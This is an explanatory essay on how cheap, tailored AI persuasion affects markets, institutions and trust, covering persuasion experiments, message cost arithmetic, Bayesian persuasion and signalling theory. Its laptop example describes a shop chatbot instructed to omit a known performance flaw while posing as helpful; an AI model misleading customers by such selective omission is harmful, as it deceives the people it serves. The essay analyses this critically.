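# Cheap, tailored persuasion by AI: its effects on markets, organisations and norms of trust

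## What AI persuasion is and which costs it lowers

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It relies mostly on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write and converse from huge amounts of text. A company can use an LLM to sell a phone contract, a charity to ask for donations, a job applicant to write a cover letter, and a fraudster to win a stranger's trust. People did all of this before LLMs, but they had to spend time writing the messages or pay someone else to write them. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan note in *Can AI persuade us?* that persuasion on a screen, which used to be a fixed text, can now be a conversation with the reader. They suspect that the scale and speed of such messages matter more than how persuasive any single one is.

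### Persuasion, manipulation and tailoring

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draw roughly this distinction, and the report adds that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. But *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) treats persuasion as an umbrella term that includes manipulation, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on that work. When a paper reports that a model is "persuasive", it is therefore worth checking whether the researchers let the model lie.

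Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. People commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulative even though both are easy to notice, which counts against one influential theory that equates manipulation with hidden influence.

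Much selling falls in the disputed area. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that she travels often and needs a laptop for editing video. The chatbot recommends a model and says, truthfully, that it weighs 1.1 kilograms, runs for fourteen hours on battery and has a screen that reviewers liked. But the laptop slows down badly on long videos, and the shop has instructed the chatbot to leave out weaknesses unless a customer asks. The customer can check the reasons she was given, but she can't take the slowdown into account because she doesn't know about it.

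Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls one version of this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

- The speaker aims to persuade the listener of some conclusion.
- The speaker sincerely holds that conclusion to be true and justified.
- The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might count against it.
- The speaker deliberately leaves that fact out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
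- The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Whether the sales pitch in the laptop case is fair depends largely on what the customer expects. Buyers expect salespeople to argue one side, so a customer who knows the chatbot is the shop's sales agent can discount what it writes and look elsewhere. If the shop presents the same chatbot as an impartial adviser, she has no reason to do either. And if the shop does not believe the laptop suits her, it behaves worse than Breakey's speaker, who is at least sincere. Breakey excuses people who lead with their strongest points on the grounds that time is short, but this excuse weakens as the conversation gets longer. A chatbot can write as much as the customer will read, so its operator can seldom claim there was no room to say more.

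Tailoring means fitting a message to a particular reader, job or situation. The chatbot tailored its case when it led with weight and battery life for a customer who travels. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that divides the work into gathering personal information, choosing which kind to use, turning it into a strategy, and delivering the message. Doing this by hand was slow and expensive. A seller can use what he knows about a customer to persuade her, by showing her the facts she needs, or to manipulate her, by hiding the ones that would put her off.

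### Which costs fall

To persuade a stranger, you have to find an argument, write it for them, answer their objections, reach them, and hold their attention long enough for the argument to work. AI makes the first three tasks much cheaper but does little to help with reaching people or holding their attention.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the work that AI saves. In the study, humans and AI systems argued for UK policy positions in text conversations with members of the public. The humans included 56 top competitive debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The researchers paid the debaters £30 an hour to study the issues beforehand, and they averaged eight hours each, so preparation cost about £240 per debater. The AI systems worked from a prompt. In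 conversation, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. That speed also makes it quicker to answer objections, since each answer has to be newly written. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while an AI system held to human speed and length made about 12.

A sender who cares about accuracy still has to pay someone, or build a tool, to check whether an argument is true, because participants in these conversations could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

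The best figures on reach come from politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose...*, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish exposure to a message from acceptance of it and estimate the cost of each. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for the AI, so a free model would have cut the cost by little more than one per cent. They then advertised a dollar for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote two or more statements to the chatbot.

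Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary video advertising. That ranking depends heavily on their assumption that the video's real-world effect is only 1% of its effect in the survey, while the chatbot's effect is undiminished. The median expert they surveyed put the video's figure at about 14%, which would bring its cost down to roughly $7 per persuaded voter.

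People have limited attention even for messages that reach them. Conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the participants had signed up for paid research, and the researchers concede that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They add that platforms control access through authentication and verification, and may tighten these controls as AI improves.

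### The price of 10,000 messages

A small calculation shows how far the cost of writing has fallen. Take 10,000 messages of 200 words, each for a different reader.

Median pay for writers was $36.98 an hour in May 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*. At the debaters' pace of 54 words in 95 seconds, a 200-word message takes just under six minutes to write, and 10,000 such messages take about 977 hours.

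AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about 0.75 English words by the rule of thumb in Puter's *Claude API Pricing*. A 200-word message is therefore about 267 tokens. Suppose that for each message the model also reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and facts about the recipient. The job then uses 10 million input tokens and 2.67 million output tokens, and the bill is

cost = (10 × input price per million) + (2.67 × output price per million).

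OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its low-cost model. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model.

| Writer | Price | Cost of 10,000 messages | Cost of one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $36.98 an hour | about $36,100 | $3.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 input, $40 output | about $187 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 input, $0.50 output | about $2.33 | 0.02 cents |

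The exact ratios depend on the assumptions. Generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message would add $5 to the Luna bill and $400 to the Fable bill. Some human labour is also much cheaper. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites reporting that trafficked workers in Myanmar's scam compounds receive the equivalent of $2.13 an hour. At that rate the human job costs about $2,080, still some 900 times the Luna bill. Prices have also fallen. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by roughly 80% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). GPT-6 Luna now costs half that reduced price for input and less than half for output.

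Whether a person reads the messages before they go out affects the cost more than any of these factors. At 250 words a minute, reading all 10,000 takes 133 hours and costs about $4,900 at the writer's wage, some 2,000 times the cost of generating them with Luna. A sender therefore gets the full saving only if nobody reads the messages first. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) found that wages were also the largest part of the cost of content when people produced propaganda with much older models, although using the models saved money as long as more than one draft in four was usable.

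The recipients need 133 hours in total to read the messages. An advertiser has to pay for that time, and the figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that it now costs far more than the writing. Employers who invite applications and public bodies that must answer complaints have already committed to reading what they receive. Someone writing to them pays almost nothing to reach them, so when writing becomes cheaper, the whole attempt becomes cheaper by nearly the same proportion.

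### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to treatments at random. Large groups formed this way are roughly alike in age, temperament, prior opinions and everything else, so a later difference between them most likely comes from the treatment. Without random assignment, people who chose to talk to a chatbot about laptops might buy more laptops simply because they were already planning to.

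A control group shows what would have happened without the persuasion. People sometimes change their answer when they hear a question twice, and a pleasant chat may make them more agreeable. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their control group a video on an unrelated topic, and Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI system about something non-political. The measured effect depends on the comparison. Members of the public acting as persuaders moved opinion 4.7 points more than the control chat did. The AI systems moved it 8.2 points more than those human persuaders did, or about 13 points more than the control chat. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.2-point difference is 6.7 to 9.7, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. If an interval includes zero, the experiment has not established a difference.

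A percentage point (pp) is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If 30% of one group and 40% of another buy a product, the effect is 10 pp, even though sales rose by a third. Researchers also use the unit for movement on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. There, a 10 pp effect means that opinions moved 10 points on average, not that one person in ten changed sides. Simon compares such a shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

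A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread. Dividing an effect by the SD makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales. If opinions have an SD of 28 points, for example, a shift of 10 points is 0.36 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move an average person to about the 64th percentile of the control group. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports results in both SDs and percentage points. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against the user's view whenever the topic came up moved them by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point. The conversion between the two units depends on the question and on how opinion divides over it, so one study's conversion should not be used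 for another.

### Moving readers and informing them

Cheap messages may matter because they can persuade people. If even a small share of conversations change someone's mind, a sender who can afford a thousand times as many may change a great many minds, provided that people are willing to take part. Randomised experiments are a good way to test whether messages persuade, at least among the people who participate in them.

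Lower costs may also matter because readers can no longer learn anything about a sender from the message. A cover letter that discussed an employer's own products used to take an applicant an evening. Few people would spend an evening on a job they did not much want, so the letter was what economists call a costly signal of interest. Any applicant can now get a similar letter from GPT-6 Luna for a fraction of a cent. Even an employer who is not persuaded by the letters may be worse off, because she can no longer use them to pick out the applicants who care about the job.

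An experiment on individual readers will mostly miss that loss, because it changes what one reader sees but not what other senders do. The value of a letter as evidence depends on what all the other applicants can send. To measure the loss, researchers need records of whole markets and institutions from before and after the tools spread.

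## Theory: why a convincing argument is hard to find and easy to accept

The debaters in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues prepared for about eight hours each, yet a member of the public could read one of their 54-word replies in about 13 seconds. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a mathematical explanation for this gap. Economists had written much about what persuaders gain, but much less about why finding something persuasive to say takes so much effort.

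### Choosing which facts to tell

In Wojtowicz's model, a sender knows a list of true facts and wants a reader to believe some claim. The sender picks which facts to report, and the reader updates her beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. The sender succeeds if the reader's confidence in the claim reaches a threshold, such as the 70% a customer might need to buy a laptop.

Formally, the model starts with a list of possible states of the world, each with a probability. The claim is true in some states and false in others, and each fact rules out certain states. After reading a selection of facts, the reader's belief is

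belief = (probability of surviving states where the claim is true) ÷ (probability of all surviving states).

The sender's problem is whether any selection brings this fraction up to the threshold.

Choosing which facts to present is difficult because facts change each other's meaning. A low price counts in a laptop's favour until the customer learns that the maker has stopped issuing updates, and then it looks like a clearance price. The sender therefore can't score the facts one at a time. With thirty facts, each either included or left out, there are 2³⁰ possible selections, or about 1.07 billion. But checking whether a proposed selection works takes only one calculation.

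Computer scientists count a problem as easy if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check in this sense, as a completed sudoku is. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most computer scientists believe none does.

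Wojtowicz proves that choosing persuasive facts is NP-complete. This would explain why law, advertising and public relations employ so many skilled people, since good selections of facts are hard to find. It would also explain why readers accept arguments they could have built from public information, since checking an argument is much easier than finding one. But checking confirms only that the reported facts support the claim strongly enough, not that they are true or that the sender has left out nothing important.

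### An error in the proof and two repairs

Researchers usually show that a problem is this hard by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. Wojtowicz starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every element exactly once. In the translation, the threshold is 1, so the sender must make the reader certain. Wojtowicz shows that the reader becomes certain when the chosen sets together contain every element and no element belongs to all of them. In the printed proof, Wojtowicz then treats "no element belongs to all of them" as if it meant "no two of them overlap".

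The sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} show the difference. No number belongs to all three, so the sender can make the reader certain by reporting all three facts. But every pair overlaps, so there is no exact cover. The translation therefore gives a yes when the answer to the original problem is no.

Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, identified this error and showed that the case with threshold 1 is easy. Facts only rule states out, so if some selection of facts makes the reader certain, reporting every fact does too. The sender therefore has only that one selection to check. Grastien then proved that the general problem is hard, using a new translation from exact cover with a threshold below 1.

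There is also a shorter repair, which starts from set cover, another NP-complete problem. Set cover asks whether K or fewer of n given sets contain every element between them, where K is smaller than n. The matching persuasion problem has these states:

- one state for each element, with weight n, in which the claim is false;
- one supporting state for each set, with weight 1, in which the claim is true;
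- one permanent doubt, with weight 1, in which the claim is false and which no fact rules out.

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Fact j rules out the elements of set j and also supporting state j. The elements work like a reader's objections, so each fact answers some of them but also removes one reason to believe the claim. The threshold is (n − K)/(n − K + 1).

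If the sender reports k facts and leaves u elements uncovered, then

belief = (n − k) / (n − k + 1 + nu).

When u is 0, the belief is (n − k)/(n − k + 1). This falls as k rises, so it meets the threshold exactly when k is at most K. When u is 1 or more, the belief is at most n/(2n + 1), which is less than a half. The threshold is at least a half because K is smaller than n, so the belief cannot reach it. The sender can therefore reach the threshold exactly when K or fewer sets cover everything, so a fast method for choosing facts would also solve set cover quickly. Since a proposed selection is easy to check, the problem is NP-complete, as Wojtowicz claimed.

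With the three sets above and K = 2, the threshold is 50%:

| Facts reported | Weight of objections left | Weight of support left | Permanent doubt | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 1 | 23% |
| Any one | 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Any two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Only the permanent doubt is consistent with all three facts, so here the claim is false. The sender can still bring the reader's belief in the claim to 50% with two true statements, as long as the third fact is never mentioned. In Grastien's construction, one state that supports the claim is also consistent with every fact, so the problem stays hard even when the claim may be true.

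### What the theorem leaves open about ordinary messages

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every list of facts, but many lists may still be easy. Wojtowicz gives the example of a sender who wants to show that an average is high and can report just the highest measurements. More generally, if each fact multiplies the odds of the claim by a fixed amount whatever else the reader knows, the sender should report every fact that raises the odds and omit the rest. For a list of thirty facts, this takes thirty decisions instead of about a billion comparisons.

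Short messages also shrink the search, since there are only 4,060 ways to choose three facts out of thirty. A computer making a million checks a second could test all of the billion or so selections of any size in about 18 minutes. With a hundred facts, a computer making a billion checks a second would need about 40 trillion years, but most senders need only a selection that works well enough. Wojtowicz compares persuasion to proving theorems, which is similarly hard in the worst case but which mathematicians do all the time.

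The difficulty also depends on how one sets up the problem. Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) studies a sender who recommends one of several actions and commits beforehand to a rule for revealing evidence about them. Dughmi and Xu found efficient algorithms for the case where the payoffs of all the actions follow the same distribution. When the distributions differ, computing the sender's best possible expected payoff is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

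LLMs run on ordinary computers, so the theorem applies to them as much as to people. It gives no reason to think that LLMs have found a general shortcut, and it doesn't measure how good their arguments are. LLMs have learned from a vast number of arguments that people already found, which may be enough for most everyday claims. The sender in the model also knows exactly what the reader believes, whereas a chatbot has to guess. Experiments link AI's persuasive effect mainly to how much information it gives in a conversation, so an LLM may not need a rare combination of facts.

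### Explaining facts the reader already has

A sender can also persuade by interpreting facts the reader already knows. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that a reader compares the interpretations she has heard and adopts the one that makes the known data most probable, given her prior beliefs. They call this probability the interpretation's fit.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor begins by treating every success rate θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If one rate governs all the start-ups, which is the truth in this example, the next one has a 57% chance of success. A persuader suggests instead that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count. On that reading the chance is 80%. The two interpretations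 fit the record as follows:

- One rate throughout: ∫θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%.
- A fresh start after two failures: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%.

The false story fits the results five times better than the true one because the persuader chose where to put the break after seeing them. An investor who judges stories by how well they fit will prefer the false one, even if an honest adviser has told her the truth.

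There is a limit to how far this can go. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new belief in any state is her prior belief, times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the fit of the interpretation. The probability of the data can't exceed 1, and she will reject an interpretation that fits worse than her own. Therefore

new belief ≤ prior belief ÷ fit of her own interpretation.

Someone who can already explain the data well is hard to persuade. The investor's own account has a fit of only 1/60, so a persuader can increase her belief in a given success rate by a factor of up to 60. If she will consider any interpretation, the persuader can raise her forecast to 99%. More data does not necessarily protect her, because the true account fits a long and fairly random record, such as a share price, poorly, and such a record gives the persuader many points at which to claim that this time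 is different.

These results depend on a rather passive reader. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she can judge interpretations but not invent them, and that she ignores the persuader's motives and the number of stories he could have told. When they let readers be warier of biased persuaders, or average over several interpretations, the main results keep their direction. An LLM can supply interpretations to either side, so a reader who asks one for rival explanations no longer quite fits the model.

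Tailoring matters because people start from different beliefs. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants two clients, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund that has had high returns. Each will buy if he thinks the fund is more than 50% likely to be good. Pat starts at 20%. He thinks good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25%, so the record raises his estimate to 43%. Oscar starts at 40% and thinks high returns are 64% likely whether a fund is good or bad, so his estimate stays at 40%.

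The broker can tell Oscar that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 40% of the time. This story fits the record as well as Oscar's own view does, and it raises his belief that the fund is good to 62.5%. The same story would raise Pat's belief to only 38%. To raise it to 57%, the broker has to tell Pat that bad funds have high returns only about 19% of the time, but Oscar would reject that story because his own view fits the record better. No single story persuades both clients, so the broker has to write to them separately. She could already do that for two clients, but an LLM makes it affordable for ten thousand.

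*Tailored Stories* (Aina 2024) considers a persuader who must speak before the evidence arrives. The persuader can offer several interpretations and let the listener pick one afterwards. For example, a politician might tell voters before an election that the count is fair and also that his opponents rig elections. Voters who expect him to win adopt the first story if he wins and the second if he loses, so they become surer that he is the rightful winner either way. A voter who kept to one interpretation could not become surer after both results, because her possible new beliefs must average out to her old one.

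Aina also works out how far such a persuader can shift a reader's beliefs. With two possible outcomes, the formula implies that he can move a reader who starts at 30% to 60% whichever occurs, but not above 60% in both cases. If the reader starts at 50%, he can induce any pair of beliefs, one for each outcome. Aina applies the same reasoning to financial advisers, who often don't know what experiences a client will use to judge their advice.

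### Sceptical readers and rival persuaders

The reader in Wojtowicz's model accepts the reported facts without asking why the sender chose them. A more suspicious reader can sometimes defeat selective disclosure entirely. Suppose laptops score from 1 to 5 on a video-editing test, with each score equally common, and any seller can prove its score for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller's laptop is average, a 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 will publish. The silent sellers then have scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 publish too. Sellers with a 2 follow for the same reason, and buyers learn to read silence as a 1.

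*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) sets out when a reader can rely on interested senders for facts she can verify. One sender may be enough if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both what matters and what the sender wants. If she is not, adding competing senders is not generally enough. Competition can make up for what she lacks if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the senders' own welfare. In other cases she needs both competition and scepticism.

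Readers are often not suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments by Jin and colleagues (2015), senders disclosed good news and withheld worse news, and receivers didn't become suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. A buyer who has never heard that some laptops slow down on long videos also can't treat a chatbot's silence on the subject as a warning. An LLM could help her here too, by listing the questions a seller would rather she didn't ask.

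Scepticism is also less effective when a seller has an innocent reason for leaving things out. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a product with two features when the seller can show the buyer only one, because advertising space or the buyer's attention is limited. A seller who knows nothing about the buyer shows one at random, while a seller with the buyer's personal data shows the one the buyer will like better.

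If the buyer's values for the two features are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a wary buyer who sees a feature worth 0.8 will infer that the hidden one is worth 0.4 on average. An unwary buyer will assume 0.5 and overvalue the product. Hoffmann and colleagues find that wary buyers often gain from this kind of tailoring, because they can use the best feature to estimate the other one. They tend to lose only if competition is too weak and the seller can also set a personal price. Even unwary buyers choose no worse when competing sellers are alike, since they overrate every product but still rank the products in the same order. A chatbot removes the limit on space, but the buyer's attention is still limited.

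Rivals do not always bring out the facts, either. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the example of two drug companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The others buy only if the chance of high effectiveness exceeds 50%. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug will suit them, or keep quiet. The companies' shares of all patients are:

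| | Company 2 keeps quiet | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 keeps quiet | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by withholding its own drug's results, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, both would publish their results. If each company could also publish results about its rival's drug, full disclosure would become an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, only if each sender can produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together.

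They also assume that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages. That was reasonable when messages cost dollars each. When messages cost a fraction of a cent, a sender can bury a rival's evidence under thousands of pages, and the reader may never get to it.

Competition helps even less when the rivals offer interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that if a second persuader wants the investor to stay away from the start-up, and she is open to any interpretation, she ends up back at her original 50%. Each side has to offer a story that fits better than the other's, and the best-fitting stories make the past look inevitable, so she can no longer use the record to predict the future. An honest adviser may also have to choose between telling her the truth and protecting her from a persuader. If he offers the true account, a persuader can still raise her forecast to 99%,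 but only to 76% if he offers a false story that fits better and leads to the correct forecast of 57%.

### Cheaper persuasion of a whole public

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what those in power would do if persuasion became cheaper, but not how persuasion works. In the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change from year to year. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to shift opinion, and the cost rises more than proportionally with the size of the shift.

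Whenever a single elite shifts public opinion, it shifts it towards an even split. If 90% of people support today's policy and the elite wants the opposite next year, it will have to shift opinion by 40 points. If support is at 50%, it can win a majority for either policy at almost no cost. An evenly divided public therefore makes it easier for the elite to change policy later, and the elite moves opinion towards that split faster as persuasion gets cheaper. Polarisation here means only that opinion is evenly split, not that the two sides dislike each other.

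In the second version, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is now just as convenient for the rival, so the elite in power may prefer to build a majority too large for the rival to reverse. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". Suppose a policy is worth 1 to each elite and shifting a share x of the public costs kx². In a two-period contest, the rival will shift at most a share 1/√k of the public. When k is 100, this is 10 percentage points, so a majority of 60% is safe. When k is 10, it is about 32 points, so the majority must be about 82%. Once k falls below 4, the rival will be willing to overturn even a unanimous public.

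Cheaper persuasion can therefore lead two competing elites to push the public towards more agreement or less. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, high persuasion costs leave wide ranges of public opinion that neither elite shifts, while at low costs both elites pull the public towards an even split.

Unlike the earlier models, this one has no rivals or sceptics, since the elite in power faces no competition while it persuades and the public does not grow suspicious. The cost in the model also covers everything needed to change minds, including reaching people, so cheaper writing may lower the total far less than it lowers the price of a message. The incentive to move opinion towards an even split comes from majority rule, so it might apply to a board that needs shareholders' votes, but not to a shop, which profits from every extra customer.

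## Theory: why effort makes a message believable

People read cover letters and apologies to learn about the writer, whereas a customer who asks about a laptop wants to learn about the laptop. But anyone can write that they are capable or sorry. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because it takes no effort or money to make, whether or not it is true. The reader therefore has to look for something the writer did that would not have been worthwhile for someone less capable or less sorry.

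### Spence's model

Michael Spence worked out this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper on why people might take degrees they will never use. The same reasoning applies to cover letters. Suppose that being judged strong instead of weak is worth 10 units of effort to an applicant. Each unit of letter quality takes a strong applicant 1 unit of effort and a weak applicant 2. The employer treats anyone who sends a letter of quality 5 or better as strong. A weak applicant would need 10 units of effort to write one, which is as much as he would gain, so he doesn't bother. A strong applicant needs only 5, so she comes out 5 ahead.

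Economists call this outcome "separation" because strong and weak applicants send different letters. In "pooling", everyone sends the same letter and the employer can only assume that each applicant is average. Separation requires only that writing the letter would take a weak applicant too much effort, even if the letter contains nothing useful.

A letter separates the two groups when it would use up a weak applicant's whole gain:

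required quality = gain ÷ weak applicant's cost per unit

strong applicant's bill = gain × (strong applicant's cost per unit ÷ weak applicant's cost per unit)

The strong applicant's bill therefore depends on the ratio of the two costs and not on how high they are.

| Cost per unit (strong, weak) | Required quality | Strong applicant's bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 10 | 5 |
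| 0.5 and 0.6 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | No quality separates them | – |

If AI halves the effort that strong and weak applicants need to write a letter of any given quality, employers come to expect letters twice as good, and strong applicants work as hard as before. If AI helps weak applicants more, so that each unit of quality takes 0.5 units of effort for strong applicants and 0.6 for weak ones, strong applicants need 8.3 units of effort to prove what used to take them 5. If both groups need the same effort, any letter worth sending for a strong applicant is also worth sending for a weak one.

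Separation also fails if employers can't distinguish between letters above a certain quality. Suppose that limit is 12. At a cost of 0.6 per unit, a weak applicant can send a letter of quality 12 for 7.2 and gain 10, so he will copy the strong applicants. Something like this may have happened on the job platform Freelancer.com. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that employers there valued customised applications before LLMs but not after.

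### Mental proof

Effort can reveal more than ability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term "mental proof" for any visible action people take to certify an invisible fact about their own minds. People need such proofs most when they have no shared history, no reputation at stake and no court or institution to punish a lie.

Effort can show that someone cares, as a cover letter did when it took an evening to write. Suppose the letter takes 6 units of effort, and an applicant would spend up to 10 units on a job they badly want but only 4 on a last resort. Only the keen applicant writes. If an LLM cuts the effort to 0.1, both send the letter. If AI only halves the effort, to 3, the half-hearted applicant will write, but someone willing to spend only 2 units still won't. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accordingly expect a signal to remain partly informative when AI reduces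 the effort for everyone without eliminating it.

People can show that they understand a subject by demonstrating what they know. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow this idea from cryptography, where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described in 1985 how one party can convince another that she knows something without revealing it. The exchange must be complete, meaning that someone with the knowledge can always pass, and valid, meaning that a pretender almost never can. Similarly, in a technical interview, the interviewer asks a few probing questions, and good answers are convincing because a candidate could hardly give them without knowing a great deal more. An LLM undermines validity because a candidate who consults one may answer well and know little else.

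A sincere apology must show both understanding and effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo take from Aaron Lazare's *On Apology* (2005) four things that an effective apology must do: identify who wronged whom, acknowledge the incident in detail, recognise the harm, and affirm that the behaviour broke a norm. Nobody can do this well without understanding what happened, so a good apology is evidence that the offender will know how to avoid repeating the offence. The effort of thinking it through is evidence that the offender values the relationship. An apology fails if it addresses the wrong offence, however heartfelt it is, or if it is accurate but seems to have taken almost no effort.

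Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that an experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023) fits this analysis. People rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI tools. Light use, such as correcting spelling and grammar, did not have these effects. If people had simply disliked AI, they would probably have rated both kinds of apology lower. But readers can react this way only when they know or suspect how the apology was written, so an offender who hides his use of AI may still be forgiven. This harms other people, because readers who learn that anyone can produce a moving apology will start to doubt the honest ones.

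Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the loss to fall hardest on people whom no institution will vouch for. They describe a student in a country without a working accreditation system. The student could once show ability and motivation by writing a thoughtful email to a professor abroad, which sometimes led to an offer of help. Once a short prompt can produce the same email, the professor has little reason to take notice of it. A student at a well-known university loses less, because she can point to her grades.

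They also concede that losing a signal can be good. Spence himself pointed out that signalling can be wasteful and can disadvantage some people, so whether people are better off without a particular signal depends on what replaces it.

### When a company sells the assistance

Spence took the costs of signalling as given. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies what happens when a company that sells AI assistance can influence them through its technology and prices. Applicants in the model have either high or low ability, and the employer wants to judge them accurately. They can offer two kinds of evidence:

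- An artifact, such as a written application, which AI can help to produce.
- Hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, which AI cannot easily supply and which gives strong applicants a larger cost advantage than writing does. The employer's capacity limits how much of it each applicant can provide.

The AI company charges a subscription fee and a price per unit of use. The employer sees the application but not whether the applicant used AI. AI saves weak applicants more effort per unit, so they find it worthwhile to subscribe for a modest letter that strong applicants would still write by hand.

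The Spence example shows why this matters. Suppose that half the applicants are strong and, for now, that there are no work trials. The AI company charges 2.8 for unlimited use, and checking and editing the AI's text costs a strong applicant 0.5 per unit of quality and a weak one 0.6. A letter of quality 2 then costs a weak applicant 4 whether he writes it by hand or subscribes, and above that quality AI is cheaper for him. For a strong applicant, AI is cheaper only above quality 5.6.

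Suppose everyone sends a letter of quality 2 and the employer treats them all as average, which is worth 5 to each. A strong applicant might try to stand out with a letter of quality 3. That would cost her 1 more, but it would cost a weak applicant with a subscription only 0.6 more, so the employer has no reason to take the better letter as a sign of strength. Moving from quality 2 to quality 20 costs either of them an extra 10.8, and the strong applicant regains her advantage only beyond 20. Being recognised as strong would gain her only another 5, so she sends the same letter as everyone else.

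The split between the fixed fee and the per-unit price matters as well as the total. If the company charges a fixed fee of 1.8 plus 0.5 per unit of quality, a weak applicant still pays it 2.8 for a letter of quality 2. But each further unit now costs him 1.1 in total, which is more than it costs a strong applicant writing by hand. A slightly better letter is therefore convincing again, and the two groups separate.

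Competition can have the same effect. Vaccari shows that when two or more companies already have identical tools, there is an equilibrium in which they charge no membership fee and sell use at the cost of the computing. If that cost is close to zero, applicants face costs of 0.5 and 0.6 from the first unit, as in the third row of the earlier table. Counting an applicant whom the employer judges weak as gaining nothing, the outcomes are:

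| Price of AI | Letter quality (strong, weak) | Strong applicant's net gain | Weak applicant's net gain | Can the employer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Fee of 2.8, unlimited use | 2 and 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Fee of 1.8, plus 0.5 per unit | 7.5 and 0 | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
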